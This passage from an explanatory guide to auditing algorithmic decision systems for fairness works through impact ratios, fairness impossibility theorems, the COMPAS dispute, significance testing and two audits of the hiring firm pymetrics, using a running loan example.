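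One of the notice's worked examples is about a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The example compares categories by *scoring rate*, the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The city's method divides each category's rate by the highest rate. The last column shows the results of dividing by the largest category's rate instead.

| Category | Applicants | Scoring rate | Ratio to highest rate | Ratio to largest category |
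|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 28 | 64.2% | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 8 | 62.5% | 0.97 | 1.67 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 16 | 62.5% | 0.97 | 1.67 |
| Black or African American | 32 | 50.0% | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Two or more races | 20 | 50.0% | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Asian | 24 | 41.7% | 0.65 | 1.11 |
| White | 40 | 37.5% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Under the city's method, four categories have ratios below 0.8. If the auditor compares everyone with white applicants, the largest category, none does. The city's method is better at revealing gaps, but here every ratio depends on the results of 28 people, and chance alone could have raised or lowered their rate. The rules let auditors leave out a category with less than 2% of the data, but these 28 people make up 17% of the sample.

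The result also depends on how the auditor defines the groups. In the notice's other example, a tool that screens résumés, the lowest ratio is 0.979 when the auditor compares the sexes and 0.84 when the auditor compares races. When the auditor combines sex and race, as the rules require, the same decisions give Native American women a ratio of 0.789. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites research showing that merging or excluding groups can produce different fairness scores from identical predictions.

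Auditors comparing many groups often want a single figure that summarizes the differences. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) lists several in use, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, the largest deviation from the average and the mean deviation from it. The first two depend on the most extreme groups, while the mean deviation can be small even when one group does very badly, if the rest do about equally well. Auditors should therefore report the rate for each group alongside any such figure.

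### Scores without a fixed cut-off

Many tools produce a score and leave the employer to decide what to do with it, so the auditor has no selection rates to compare. The first draft of New York's rules compared the groups' average scores. The final version uses the scoring rate, which is in effect the share of each group that would be accepted if the employer took the top half of all applicants.

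In the loan example, the median of all 2,000 scores lies between 80 and 90. In group A, 600 of 1,000 applicants score above the median, compared with 400 of 1,000 in group B, so the scoring rates are 60% and 40% and the impact ratio is 0.67. The ratio varies with the cut-off, and at the bank's real threshold it is 0.625.

| Lowest score accepted | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Impact ratio |
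|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 40% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 90 (top half) | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 80 (the bank's threshold of 70) | 80% | 50% | 0.625 |
| 60 | 90% | 62.5% | 0.69 |
| 20 (everyone) | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The city's method would understate the disparity for a bank that lent only to people who scored 95. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) make this objection to the median in *Local Law 144*, and a similar one to the average. They imagine two groups whose scores follow bell curves centered on 50, one narrower than the other. The averages and medians are identical, so both methods give a ratio of 1, which indicates parity. But if the standard deviations are 5 and 15, a cut-off of 65 would admit about 16% of the more spread-out group and about 0.1% of the other. A cut-off of 35 would favor the narrower group instead.

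Filippi and colleagues, from the London firm Holistic AI, then looked for this problem in data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company. The company had built ten models that scored candidates from 0 to 100, and it passed those who scored above 50. For each model, the researchers compared the ratio at the median with the ratio at the company's real cut-off, by sex and by ethnicity. In 4 of the 20 comparisons, the two methods disagreed about whether a group's ratio fell below 0.8. In 3 of those, the median method missed a gap that the real cut-off showed.

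In one model, the ratio for candidates of two or more ethnicities was 0.85 at the median and 0.89 for average scores, but 0.75 at the real cut-off. For Black candidates, it was 0.72 at the median and 0.70 at the cut-off, but 0.84 for average scores. Another weakness of comparing averages is that the result depends on where the scale starts. The bank's average scores are 80 and 60, a ratio of 0.75. Adding 100 points to everybody's score would raise the ratio to 0.89 without changing anyone's rank.

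Filippi and colleagues suggest calculating the impact ratio at every possible cut-off and reporting either the average ratio or the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. For the candidates of two or more ethnicities, the average was 0.83, but the ratio reached 0.8 at only 65% of cut-offs. Both measures give cut-offs that nobody would use the same weight as realistic ones, unless the auditor indicates which are likely. The researchers therefore recommend that auditors who know the real cut-off treat the problem as an ordinary yes-or-no decision. If the cut-off is unknown, a table like the one for the bank is probably more useful than any single number, since an employer can look up the row for the cut-off it intends to use.

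### Prices, credit limits and rankings

Auditors need a different comparison for prices because everyone in the data may have been accepted. Suppose the bank's price list gives lower interest rates to people with higher scores. Based on the scores of the people the bank accepts, group A should pay 7.5% on average and group B 7.6%. Group A does pay 7.5%, but group B pays 8.1%, because loan officers may adjust the rate. Of the gap of 0.6 percentage points, 0.1 comes from the difference in scores and 0.5 from charging people with the same score different rates.

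The four-fifths rule is of little use here. Dividing 7.5 by 8.1 gives 0.93, which passes, but the gap costs a group B borrower about $60 a year on a $10,000 balance. The auditors also shouldn't assume that the 0.1 is fair, since the score might underrate group B. One check is to compare what each group pays with what it costs the lender, because a group that pays more but doesn't cost more is being overcharged. An insurer can do the same by calculating the share of each group's premiums that it pays out in claims.

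When comparing credit limits, the auditors have to decide whether to include refused applicants. If the bank gives accepted applicants in both groups an average limit of $5,000, there is no gap among its customers. Counting each refused applicant as $0 gives averages of $4,000 for group A and $2,500 for group B. The averages for accepted applicants describe how the bank sets limits, while the averages for all applicants describe how much credit each group obtains. Since a few large limits can raise an average, the auditors should also compare medians and the share of each group with a limit too small to be useful.

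Rankings matter when recruiters rarely read to the end of a list of candidates. Auditors estimate each position's *exposure*, the attention it is likely to attract. A common formula gives position k an exposure of 1 ÷ log₂(k + 1), so the first position counts as 1, the second as 0.63 and the sixth as 0.36. If three candidates from group A hold the first three places and three from group B the next three, average exposure is 0.71 for group A and 0.39 for group B, a ratio of 0.55. Exposure can differ this much even when scores are close. If the six candidates scored 90, 89, 88, 87, 86 and 85, the group averages would differ by only 3 points.

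*Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) describes measures that compare groups' exposure directly and others that first divide exposure by how relevant each group's members are to the search. It finds that most existing ranking measures have only some of the properties an auditor would want. Some measures give a nearly ideal result even when the ranking disadvantages a small group, so auditors should also check where that group's members appear in the list.

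### Individual and counterfactual fairness

Group measures compare averages, so a bank can satisfy one while treating individuals arbitrarily. When the bank cancelled half of group B's approvals at random, its decisions still satisfied predictive parity, but people with identical records received opposite answers.

*Individual fairness*, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. The difference between two applicants' chances of a loan must not exceed the distance between them, a measure of how different they are. Someone has to define this distance, for example by deciding how a nurse with two years in a job compares with a shopkeeper who has ten, and the definition could be biased. A strict threshold also conflicts with the principle, because a bank with a cutoff of 70 refuses an applicant who scores 69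 and accepts one who scores 71.

A decision about a person is *counterfactually fair* if they would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. Changing the group in the person's file isn't enough to test this, because group membership may have affected other things in the file. An applicant from group B might have lived in a different district or found steadier work as a member of group A. Auditors therefore need a causal model, usually a diagram showing which characteristics influence which others, to work out what else to change.

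Nobody can observe what an applicant's life would have been like as a member of another group, so much of the causal diagram rests on judgment. Two analysts who disagree about whether group membership affects where people live could reach opposite conclusions from the same records. The confusion matrix requires far fewer assumptions, which is a good reason to start with it, but it can't show whether an individual applicant would have been treated differently if they belonged to another group.

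## Why the measures conflict and how to choose one

The bank's lending satisfies predictive parity and calibration but fails demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. A better model could narrow the gaps between the groups but could not close all of them, because when two groups have different base rates, equalizing some of the rates in a confusion matrix makes others unequal.

### The arithmetic of the conflict

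Let p be a group's base rate, here the share who would repay. If the bank accepts a share TPR of the people who would repay and a share FPR of those who would default, its good loans make up TPR × p of the group and its bad loans FPR × (1 − p). PPV is the share of accepted applicants who would repay, so the ratio of bad loans to good ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore:

(1 − PPV)/PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]

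Rearranging gives an identity that holds for any group and any decision rule:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The loan example obeys it.

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | TPR | Product (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.8/0.2 = 4 | 0.1/0.9 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Group B | 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 | 0.1/0.9 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

Suppose the bank improved its model so that it accepted 90% of creditworthy applicants in group B, as it does in group A, while 90% of its borrowers in each group still repaid. TPR and PPV would then be the same in both groups, but FPR would be 1.5 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.90 = 0.15 in group B and 0.40 in group A. The difference comes entirely from p/(1 − p), which the bank does not control.

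Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to prove that if a score satisfies predictive parity at some threshold and the base rates differ between groups, then the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across groups at that threshold. There are a few exceptions. If the bank accepted no future defaulters, FPR would be 0 and PPV would be 1 in both groups, and the bank could set TPR at any common level. If it accepted only defaulters, TPR and PPV would be 0 in both groups, and it could set FPR at any common level. If it accepted nobody, PPV would be undefined.

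Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. They consider three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who lack it also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. If the base rates are equal, even a useless score that assigns everyone the base rate meets all three.

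The bank's figures illustrate their proof. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group, read as a probability, equals the share of people who would repay. Let x be the average score of people who would default and y the average score of people who would repay, and assume that each is the same in both groups. Then group A requires 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.8, and group B requires 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. The bank's score is calibrated but far from perfect, so the averages differ between groups. People who would repay score 86 on average in group A and 78 in group B, and people who would default score 55 on average in group A and 33 in group B.

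The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, so replacing the model with loan officers would not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that when base rates differ, equal average scores across whole groups are incompatible with calibration. They are also incompatible with meeting the other two conditions together.

### What each choice costs

To compare the options financially, suppose the bank gains 100 on each repaid loan and loses 400 on each default. It then breaks even on an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. The table uses the five-score version of the example and assumes that, under each rule, the bank accepts group B's highest-scoring applicants first.

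| Rule | Group B: good and bad loans | Share of group B's loans repaid | Wrong refusals, A and B | Result from group B | Result from both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present threshold of 70 for everyone | 450 and 50 | 0.90 | 10% and 25% | 25,000 | 65,000 |
| Threshold of 60 for everyone | 525 and 100 | 0.84 | 2.5% and 12.5% | 12,500 | 42,500 |
| Threshold of 60 for group B only | 525 and 100 | 0.84 | 10% and 12.5% | 12,500 | 52,500 |
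| Equalized odds | 540 and 160 | 0.77 | 10% and 10% | −10,000 | 30,000 |
| Equal selection rates | 560 and 240 | 0.70 | 10% and 6.7% | −40,000 | 0 |

Under equalized odds, the bank has to accept 90% of group B's 600 creditworthy applicants and 40% of the 400 who would default. It does this by accepting everyone who scores 60 or more and a lottery-chosen 75 of the 375 people who score 20. Only 15 of those 75 would repay. The first 75 additional good loans in group B cost the bank 12,500 and the next 15 cost 22,500, so closing most of the gap costs much less than closing all of it.

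Equal selection rates require 800 loans in group B, where only 600 people would repay. Even a perfect model could not raise the share of those loans that are repaid above 0.75, and the bank's score achieves 0.70.

The present rule also does harm, but to the applicants. If the bank refused creditworthy people in group B at the same rate as in group A, it would wrongly refuse 60 of them instead of 150. But equalized odds would add 110 defaults in group B.

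A bank could satisfy equalized odds at a lower cost by treating applicants worse. It could raise group A's threshold to 90 and accept 70% of that group's creditworthy applicants and 20% of its future defaulters. It could match those rates in group B by refusing all 100 people who score 80 and lending instead to 75 who score 60 and 25 who score 20. The bank would make 50,000 rather than 30,000, and 190 fewer creditworthy people would get loans than do now. An audit that checks only for equalized odds would pass this rule, so auditors also need to count how many people in each group gain or lose loans.

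### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these measures concerns COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. Here a "positive" is a high-risk label, so a false positive harms the person who receives it. The figures in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* count both medium and high scores as high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
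| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but scored as high risk | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Reoffended, but scored as low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those scored as high risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe (now equivant), the company that made COMPAS, analyzed the same data and based its response on the last row, predictive parity. A high-risk label meant about the same thing for both races. The company's *Response to ProPublica*, published on its website, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias.

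Both sides' calculations were correct. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and the score's predictive values were nearly equal for the two groups, the identity guarantees that the error rates will differ. Chouldechova calculated that giving Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants, while keeping predictive parity, would raise the share of Black reoffenders whom the score missed from 28% to about 70%. This would make the score much less useful.

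The gap in error rates could still lead to longer sentences for Black defendants. Chouldechova shows that, among defendants who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between Black and white defendants equals the time a high-risk label adds multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label added ten months, the difference would be about 2.1 months. The gap in error rates also persists among people with few earlier offenses. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, after adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offenses and type of charge.

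Nevertheless, a gap in false positive rates can't show on its own that the score is biased, because an accurate, calibrated score would produce one too. Predictive parity is equally weak evidence that the score is fair, because the file records arrests, not offenses. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. The choice of measure should depend on how courts use the score. If a judge uses it to decide whom to detain, the important error is detaining someone without cause, which the false positive rate measures. If it directs help to people at risk of reoffending, as some risk scores do, the important error is leaving someone out.

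### How much the theorems matter in practice

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which few auditors demand. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values to each differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points. It found that many combinations satisfy all three limits when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and some do when they differ by up to 20.

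They then tested 32 combinations of outcome and group in five datasets, on subjects such as exams, loans, diabetes and employment. For each, they searched for a set of people to select that met all three limits without lowering the predictive value, which they capped at 70%. Only three combinations had no such set at any size. One was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. A task on New York travel times had an even larger gap between racial groups but did have solutions, probably because its base rates were closer to 50%. Solutions were also easier to find for small programs, since selecting only the clearest cases raises the predictive value. Splitting groups more finely, by race and sex together, made solutions harder to find.

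This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that the special cases become unavoidable as the tolerance shrinks toward zero, because a tolerance of 5 points is far from zero. The more serious limitation is that Bell and colleagues used known outcomes to pick each set of people. They proved that a suitable set exists, but a lender that doesn't know who will repay may have no way to find it.

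In the loan example, success could mean that the bank accepts only people who score 95 from group A, but from group B accepts everyone who scores 95 and half of those who score 90, chosen by lottery.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans: good and bad | 380 and 20 | 280 and 20 |
| TPR | 0.475 | 0.467 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| PPV | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The two groups are within 5 points of each other on all three rates, despite a base-rate gap of 20 points. But the bank now makes only 660 good loans, down from 1,170, and wrongly refuses more than half of the creditworthy applicants in each group. Much milder rules could also meet the limits, but the bank would have to refuse some people in group B while accepting others in the same group with lower scores. Approximate fairness is therefore a good target for a program with few places, but not for a lender that would have to cut its lending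 to reach it.

### The case for one threshold

A more radical reply is that unequal error rates are often not a sign of unfairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. The costs above would put the bank's threshold at 400/(100 + 400) = 80%. The present rule selects the same people, because nobody in the example scores between 60 and 80. Lending to someone below the threshold loses money on average, and refusing someone above it gives up an expected profit, whichever group the person belongs to.

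Error rates depend on people far from the threshold as well as those close to it. If more of one group are clearly safe borrowers, the bank will wrongly refuse a smaller share of that group even though it treats everyone near the threshold alike. Because of this problem, which economists call infra-marginality, a gap in wrong refusals can come from a stricter standard for one group or from a difference in how risk is spread within the groups.

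Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that a single risk threshold gives the best overall result when the harms being weighed are the same for everyone. The best rule with equal selection rates or equal false positive rates generally needs a different threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) give an example using the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute. Suppose detention is justified when a defendant's risk of violent crime is at least 25%. Equalizing false positive rates would mean detaining white defendants at 17% and Black defendants only at 31%. (The 2018 text prints these two figures the other way round, but its argument requires this order.) White defendants with risks between 17% and 25% would then be jailed even though their risk is too low to justify it. Releasing Black defendants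 with risks between 25% and 31% would mostly harm Black communities, because people mostly commit violent crimes against someone they know.

They also show that a less accurate score can look fairer. Blurring the differences between high-risk and low-risk Black defendants equalizes the false positive rates, but by then the score ranks a reoffender above a non-reoffender only 57% of the time, down from 76%. In a longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that imposing formal definitions of fairness typically leads to policies that are worse on every objective than some available alternative. The rule above that refused group B's 80-scorers is a small example, since it left both the bank and creditworthy applicants in each group worse off.

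This is a strong argument against forcing error rates to be equal, but it depends heavily on accurate risk estimates. A bank that doesn't collect data on rent payments may underrate people who have no other credit history, and a uniform threshold then carries that error into its lending decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and add that a single threshold may not suit cases where costs differ between people, money is scarce or decisions have wider effects, such as on the long-run distribution of wealth. A gap in error rates is therefore still a good reason to investigate, although it may have an innocent explanation.

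### Where the base rates come from

Both the theorems and the case for one threshold take the base rates as given. According to the bank's records, 60% of group B would repay. If some of the 40% recorded as defaulters only paid late, the true gap between the groups is smaller and so is the conflict. The conflict would disappear entirely only if the bank had mislabeled 200 of group B's 400 recorded defaulters. Checking a sample of files would show whether errors on that scale are plausible.

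Base rates can also be accurate and still reflect injustice. People in group B might default more often because employers pay them less or because earlier lenders charged them more. Corbett-Davies and Goel grant that past discrimination produced some of the group differences in the criminal records they use, but say it would be misleading to call a model unfair for measuring existing risk accurately. That is a reasonable standard for the model, but a company also has to decide whether to act on the risk. Lending to people who can't repay would leave them worse off, so a bank that wants to help may do better to offer smaller loans or a lower interest rate. Past disadvantage is a stronger reason to accept people with lower predicted performance when an employer is deciding whom to train, because the training can change the outcome.

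### The best available trade-offs

Wilms and Heitz (*Fairness vs Performance*, 2026) study which trade-offs between fairness and performance are possible, whatever method a company uses to build its model. They look for the Pareto frontier, the set of rules whose fairness can't be improved without losing some performance. For a broad class of fairness measures, the rules on the frontier apply thresholds to each person's chance of success, set separately for each group. Changing the training data, the fitting procedure or the final cut-offs can't produce a better trade-off.

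Some of these thresholds accept people with a lower chance of success ahead of people with a higher one. For example, a lender that had to bring one group's repayment rate down to another's could accept that group's weaker applicants and refuse its stronger ones. Wilms and Heitz link such thresholds to measures based on how much a decision benefits or harms people. Auditors should check for them whenever a model has been adjusted for fairness, because they can satisfy the group measure while disadvantaging the group's stronger candidates.

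The frontier is also relevant to the legal search for a less discriminatory alternative. If the bank's rule lies well inside the frontier, some other rule would narrow the gap at no cost to the bank. Checking this requires only a good estimate of how repayment chances are distributed within each group. However, the frontier includes rules with separate thresholds, which the law may forbid, so a lawful alternative may not exist even when the bank's rule lies well inside it. In one experiment, a model that never received the protected characteristic still learned to apply different thresholds to the two groups, so a company can't assume that leaving the group column out of a fairness-trained model avoids this legal problem. The frontier also moves when the bank obtains better information about applicants.

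### Choosing a measure

No rule will satisfy every measure, so the company should choose one main measure and set limits on one or two others to catch side effects.

*Whether selection hurts or helps.* When a system selects people for a fraud investigation or detention, the harm comes from selecting someone who did nothing, so auditors should compare false positive rates. When it selects people for something useful, the harm comes from missing someone who qualifies or needs help. Bell and colleagues consider false negative rates suitable for such assistive systems.

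If the label is faulty, it is best to fix it. Until then, selection rates are the safer warning sign because they don't depend on the label. They are only a warning, though. Ferrara's *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that selection rates don't separate bias from the influence of a relevant qualification, and that correcting for differences in them can make the decisions less useful.

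The choice of measure depends partly on whether places are scarce. A lender can usually make another good loan, but a program with 100 places has to turn somebody away for each person it adds. Auditors of such a program need to ask how the places should be shared, for instance in proportion to need. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that fairness principles based on people's benefits, rather than on errors, can also be incompatible.

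It helps to write down roughly how much harm each kind of mistake does, and to whom. If a company could close a gap between groups by making more mistakes that cost it little and don't harm the people affected, it has little excuse for leaving the gap open.

American job discrimination law starts by comparing groups' selection rates, so an employer has to calculate them even if it considers another measure fairer. The ban on separate cut-offs for each race applies whichever measure the employer chooses.

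### A loan, a job screen and a care program

| | Personal loan | Job screen | Care program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Helps, unless the borrower defaults | Helps | Helps |
| Label | Fairly good, but missing for refused applicants | Often weak, such as managers' ratings of past hires | Good if it records illness, poor if it records spending |
| Places | Not strictly limited | Limited interviews | Limited |
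| Costliest error for the person | Refusal of a good borrower, or a loan that ends in default | Rejection of a qualified candidate | Omission of a sick patient |
| Main measure | Equal opportunity | Selection rates at the real cut-off | Equal opportunity, among patients who are in fact ill |
| Limit on side effects | Repaid share in each group | Evidence that the score predicts job performance | Same illness at the same score |

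For the loan, equal opportunity fits because the main harm is refusing people who would repay. To measure it, the bank needs outcomes for a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, or some other estimate of their outcomes. Requiring a minimum share of loans to be repaid guards against closing the gap with loans that people can't afford. The gap is 15 points, and the bank's limit is 5. Lowering the threshold to 60 for everyone would cut the gap to 10 points, and raising it to 90 would cut it to about 8. No common threshold on this score meets the limit unless the bank lends to everybody, so the bank will have to look for different inputs or a different model.

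In the job screen, the label is usually the weakest part. An employer knows how well its past hires performed, often only through their managers' opinions, and can't know how the people it rejected would have done. Comparing selection rates avoids that problem and matches the legal test. Chouldechova also considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring. The employer can start by inviting more candidates from every group, since interviewing an unsuitable candidate takes perhaps an hour, while rejecting a good one may deprive that person of a job. If the gap in selection rates remains, the employer has to show that the score measures something the job requires.

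Equal selection rates would be the wrong choice for the care program. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another are seriously ill, and there are 90 places. Splitting the places equally would reach at most 30% of the sick patients in the first group and 15% in the second. Splitting them 30 to 60 would reach 20% in each, if the program could identify who was ill. The label should record illness, not spending, as the Impact-Pro case showed. Doctors may also use the scores to decide whom to refer, so patients with equal scores should be about equally ill in both groups. With so few places, the hospital has a better chance than the bank of keeping several measures within a few points of each other.

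## Telling a real disparity from noise or averaging

A gap between two groups can arise by chance, and averaging can hide a real one. The bank's gap of 30 percentage points among 2,000 applicants is too large to be due to chance, but most audits involve smaller gaps, smaller groups or many decisions at once.

### Size and significance

Suppose an employer accepts 20 of 40 applicants from group A and 15 of 40 from group B. The rates are 50% and 37.5%, so the impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. One more acceptance in group B would have raised it to 0.80. If every applicant had a 50% chance of acceptance, one group's rate would still fall below four-fifths of the other's about three times in ten.

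The usual way to check for chance is the *two-proportion z-test*, which compares the gap with the size of gap that luck alone tends to produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. In the example, p is 35 ÷ 80 = 0.4375, the denominator (the *standard error*) is 0.111, and z is 0.125 ÷ 0.111, or about 1.1. Analysts usually call a gap significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, because luck produces a z that large only about 5% of the time when the true rates are equal. With a z of 1.1, luck could easily explain the gap.

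Suppose a much larger employer accepts 50% of 10,000 applicants from group A and 45% of 10,000 from group B. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule, but z is about 7.

| | Small employer | Large employer | The bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants per group | 40 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Acceptance rates | 50% and 37.5% | 50% and 45% | 80% and 50% |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.625 |
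| z | 1.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 95% interval for the gap, in points | −9 to 34 | 3.6 to 6.4 | 26 to 34 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.45 to 1.24 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.58 to 0.67 |

The ratio measures how large the disparity is, and z measures how confident an auditor can be that it isn't zero. Quadrupling the number of applicants doubles z and leaves the ratio unchanged, so neither can replace the other. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, call the four-fifths rule a crude test that often flags too much or too little. The small employer is an example of flagging too much, and the large one may be an example of flagging too little, since its 5-point gap means 500 fewer acceptances for group B.

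Even when a bank has records of every applicant, chance can matter. Auditors usually want to know how the same process would treat the next 2,000 applicants, and for that purpose the past 2,000 are a sample. Chance doesn't matter if the question is only what happened to those past applicants.

The last two rows of the table show *confidence intervals*, ranges from a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. They are more useful than z because an auditor can compare them directly with a limit set in advance. The bank's limit for the gap in wrong refusals is 5 points. The measured gap is 15 points, with an interval of 11 to 19, so the whole interval is above the limit. This assumes the bank knows who would have repaid. If it estimated this by approving a random fifth of the people it normally refuses, the interval would widen to about 8 to 22 points. The conclusion would be the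 same, but if the true gap were 8 points, the auditor probably couldn't tell whether it exceeded the limit.

If the interval extends to both sides of the limit, the auditor doesn't yet know whether the disparity is within the limit. Companies have an incentive to report such results as "no significant disparity", which readers easily mistake for "no disparity". The small employer's data, for example, are compatible with a gap of 34 points.

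Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) show in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that a fixed limit and a significance test can disagree. They trained models on 20 random splits of COMPAS and of Adult, a file of census records used to predict income, and compared each group's rate of favorable predictions with everyone else's. For one small group in COMPAS, a limit of 10 points found a violation in about half the splits, depending on who landed in the test set, while their interval-based test gave the same answer every time. For a large group in Adult, the gap stayed under 10 points, so the fixed limit missed it, but the test found it significant.

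One proposal is to replace a fixed limit on the gap between groups with a significance test. This solves the problem that chance alone can push the gap past the limit when groups are small. But when groups are large enough, a test for any difference from zero will flag a gap of half a percentage point. It is better to keep the limit and check whether the gap's confidence interval lies above it, below it or across it.

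### Averages that hide or create a gap

Suppose an employer uses the same screening tool for two jobs, and 500 people from each group apply for each one.

| | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

Each job has a significant gap (z = 6.3) and fails the four-fifths rule, but the two groups' selection rates are equal when the jobs are combined. A group B applicant for job 1 does not benefit when the employer favors other group B applicants for job 2.

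Averaging across jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any one job. Suppose a tool accepts 60% of applicants for job 1 and 20% for job 2, regardless of group. If 800 people from group A apply for job 1 and 200 for job 2, and group B does the reverse, the overall acceptance rates are 52% for A and 28% for B, a ratio of 0.54, even though the tool treats the groups identically within each job. The employer might still need to ask why so few people from group B apply for the job that is easier to get, but changing the tool would not answer that question.

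Auditors should therefore calculate rates for each job, or whichever unit they chose when they wrote the audit question, before they calculate any total. Dividing a job by month and branch may leave groups too small to test. When units are too small to test alone, auditors can average the gaps within them, weighting each by the unit's number of applicants. This avoids the false gap in the second example, but opposite gaps like those in the table would still cancel out.

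### Two audits of pymetrics

Two outside studies of the hiring-software firm pymetrics reached apparently opposite conclusions. Job applicants play the firm's online games, which are meant to measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the client's successful employees, typically 50 to 100 people, from other players in the pymetrics database. The model either recommends each applicant or does not.

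Wilson and colleagues carried out the 2020 audit. The firm funded it through a grant to their university, paid before they delivered their findings. The contract let them publish unfavorable results after giving the firm 30 days to fix any problem. The auditors read the code, watched a data scientist build a model, and worked with the full data from one client project.

pymetrics promised that every model would pass the four-fifths rule before launch. To check this, it ran each model on a test set of past players, usually more than 10,000, drawn in equal proportions from each group, and calculated impact ratios at two cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles. If no model passed, it deployed none. The auditors found that the code ran this check correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also tried to get a biased model past the check by feeding in manipulated data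 about a client's employees, but failed.

The auditors also looked for weaknesses in the human part of the process. The software let a data scientist launch a model without running the check, but the firm required a checklist of more than 100 questions and review by a second data scientist. The auditors also worried that pymetrics filled in missing game results with the median for all players, even though some groups had more missing results than others. Filling them in by other methods made little difference to the ratios. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they had agreed.

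The auditors did not examine the choice of the four-fifths rule, whether the games predict job performance, or how models behaved after launch. They could not confirm that the test set resembled real job seekers, because it included only people who had applied through earlier clients and had volunteered their demographic details. The firm said it tested deployed models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. This somewhat reassured the auditors, but they did not audit that process either.

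The later study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), obtained records of 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million real people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information before publication but could not veto the findings.

Across all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. With this many applications, the gap can't be due to chance (z is roughly 40), but the ratio passes the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics's own research had also found. A separate analysis of each position counted a group as adversely affected only if its ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%)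 showed adverse impact against them. These positions drew many applicants and received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

If the models at those positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most-recommended group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports that 26% of Black applicants were affected, but that figure is the share of their applications. About 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.

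| | Wilson and colleagues | Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the firm run the check it promises? | What happened to applicants? |
| Evidence | Code, documents, one client's data | 4.2 million recommendations |
| People in the test | Past players, in equal proportions from each group | Everyone who applied and stated their race |
| Unit | A model before launch | A position, over four years |
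| Result | The check works | 82 of 772 positions show adverse impact against Black applicants |

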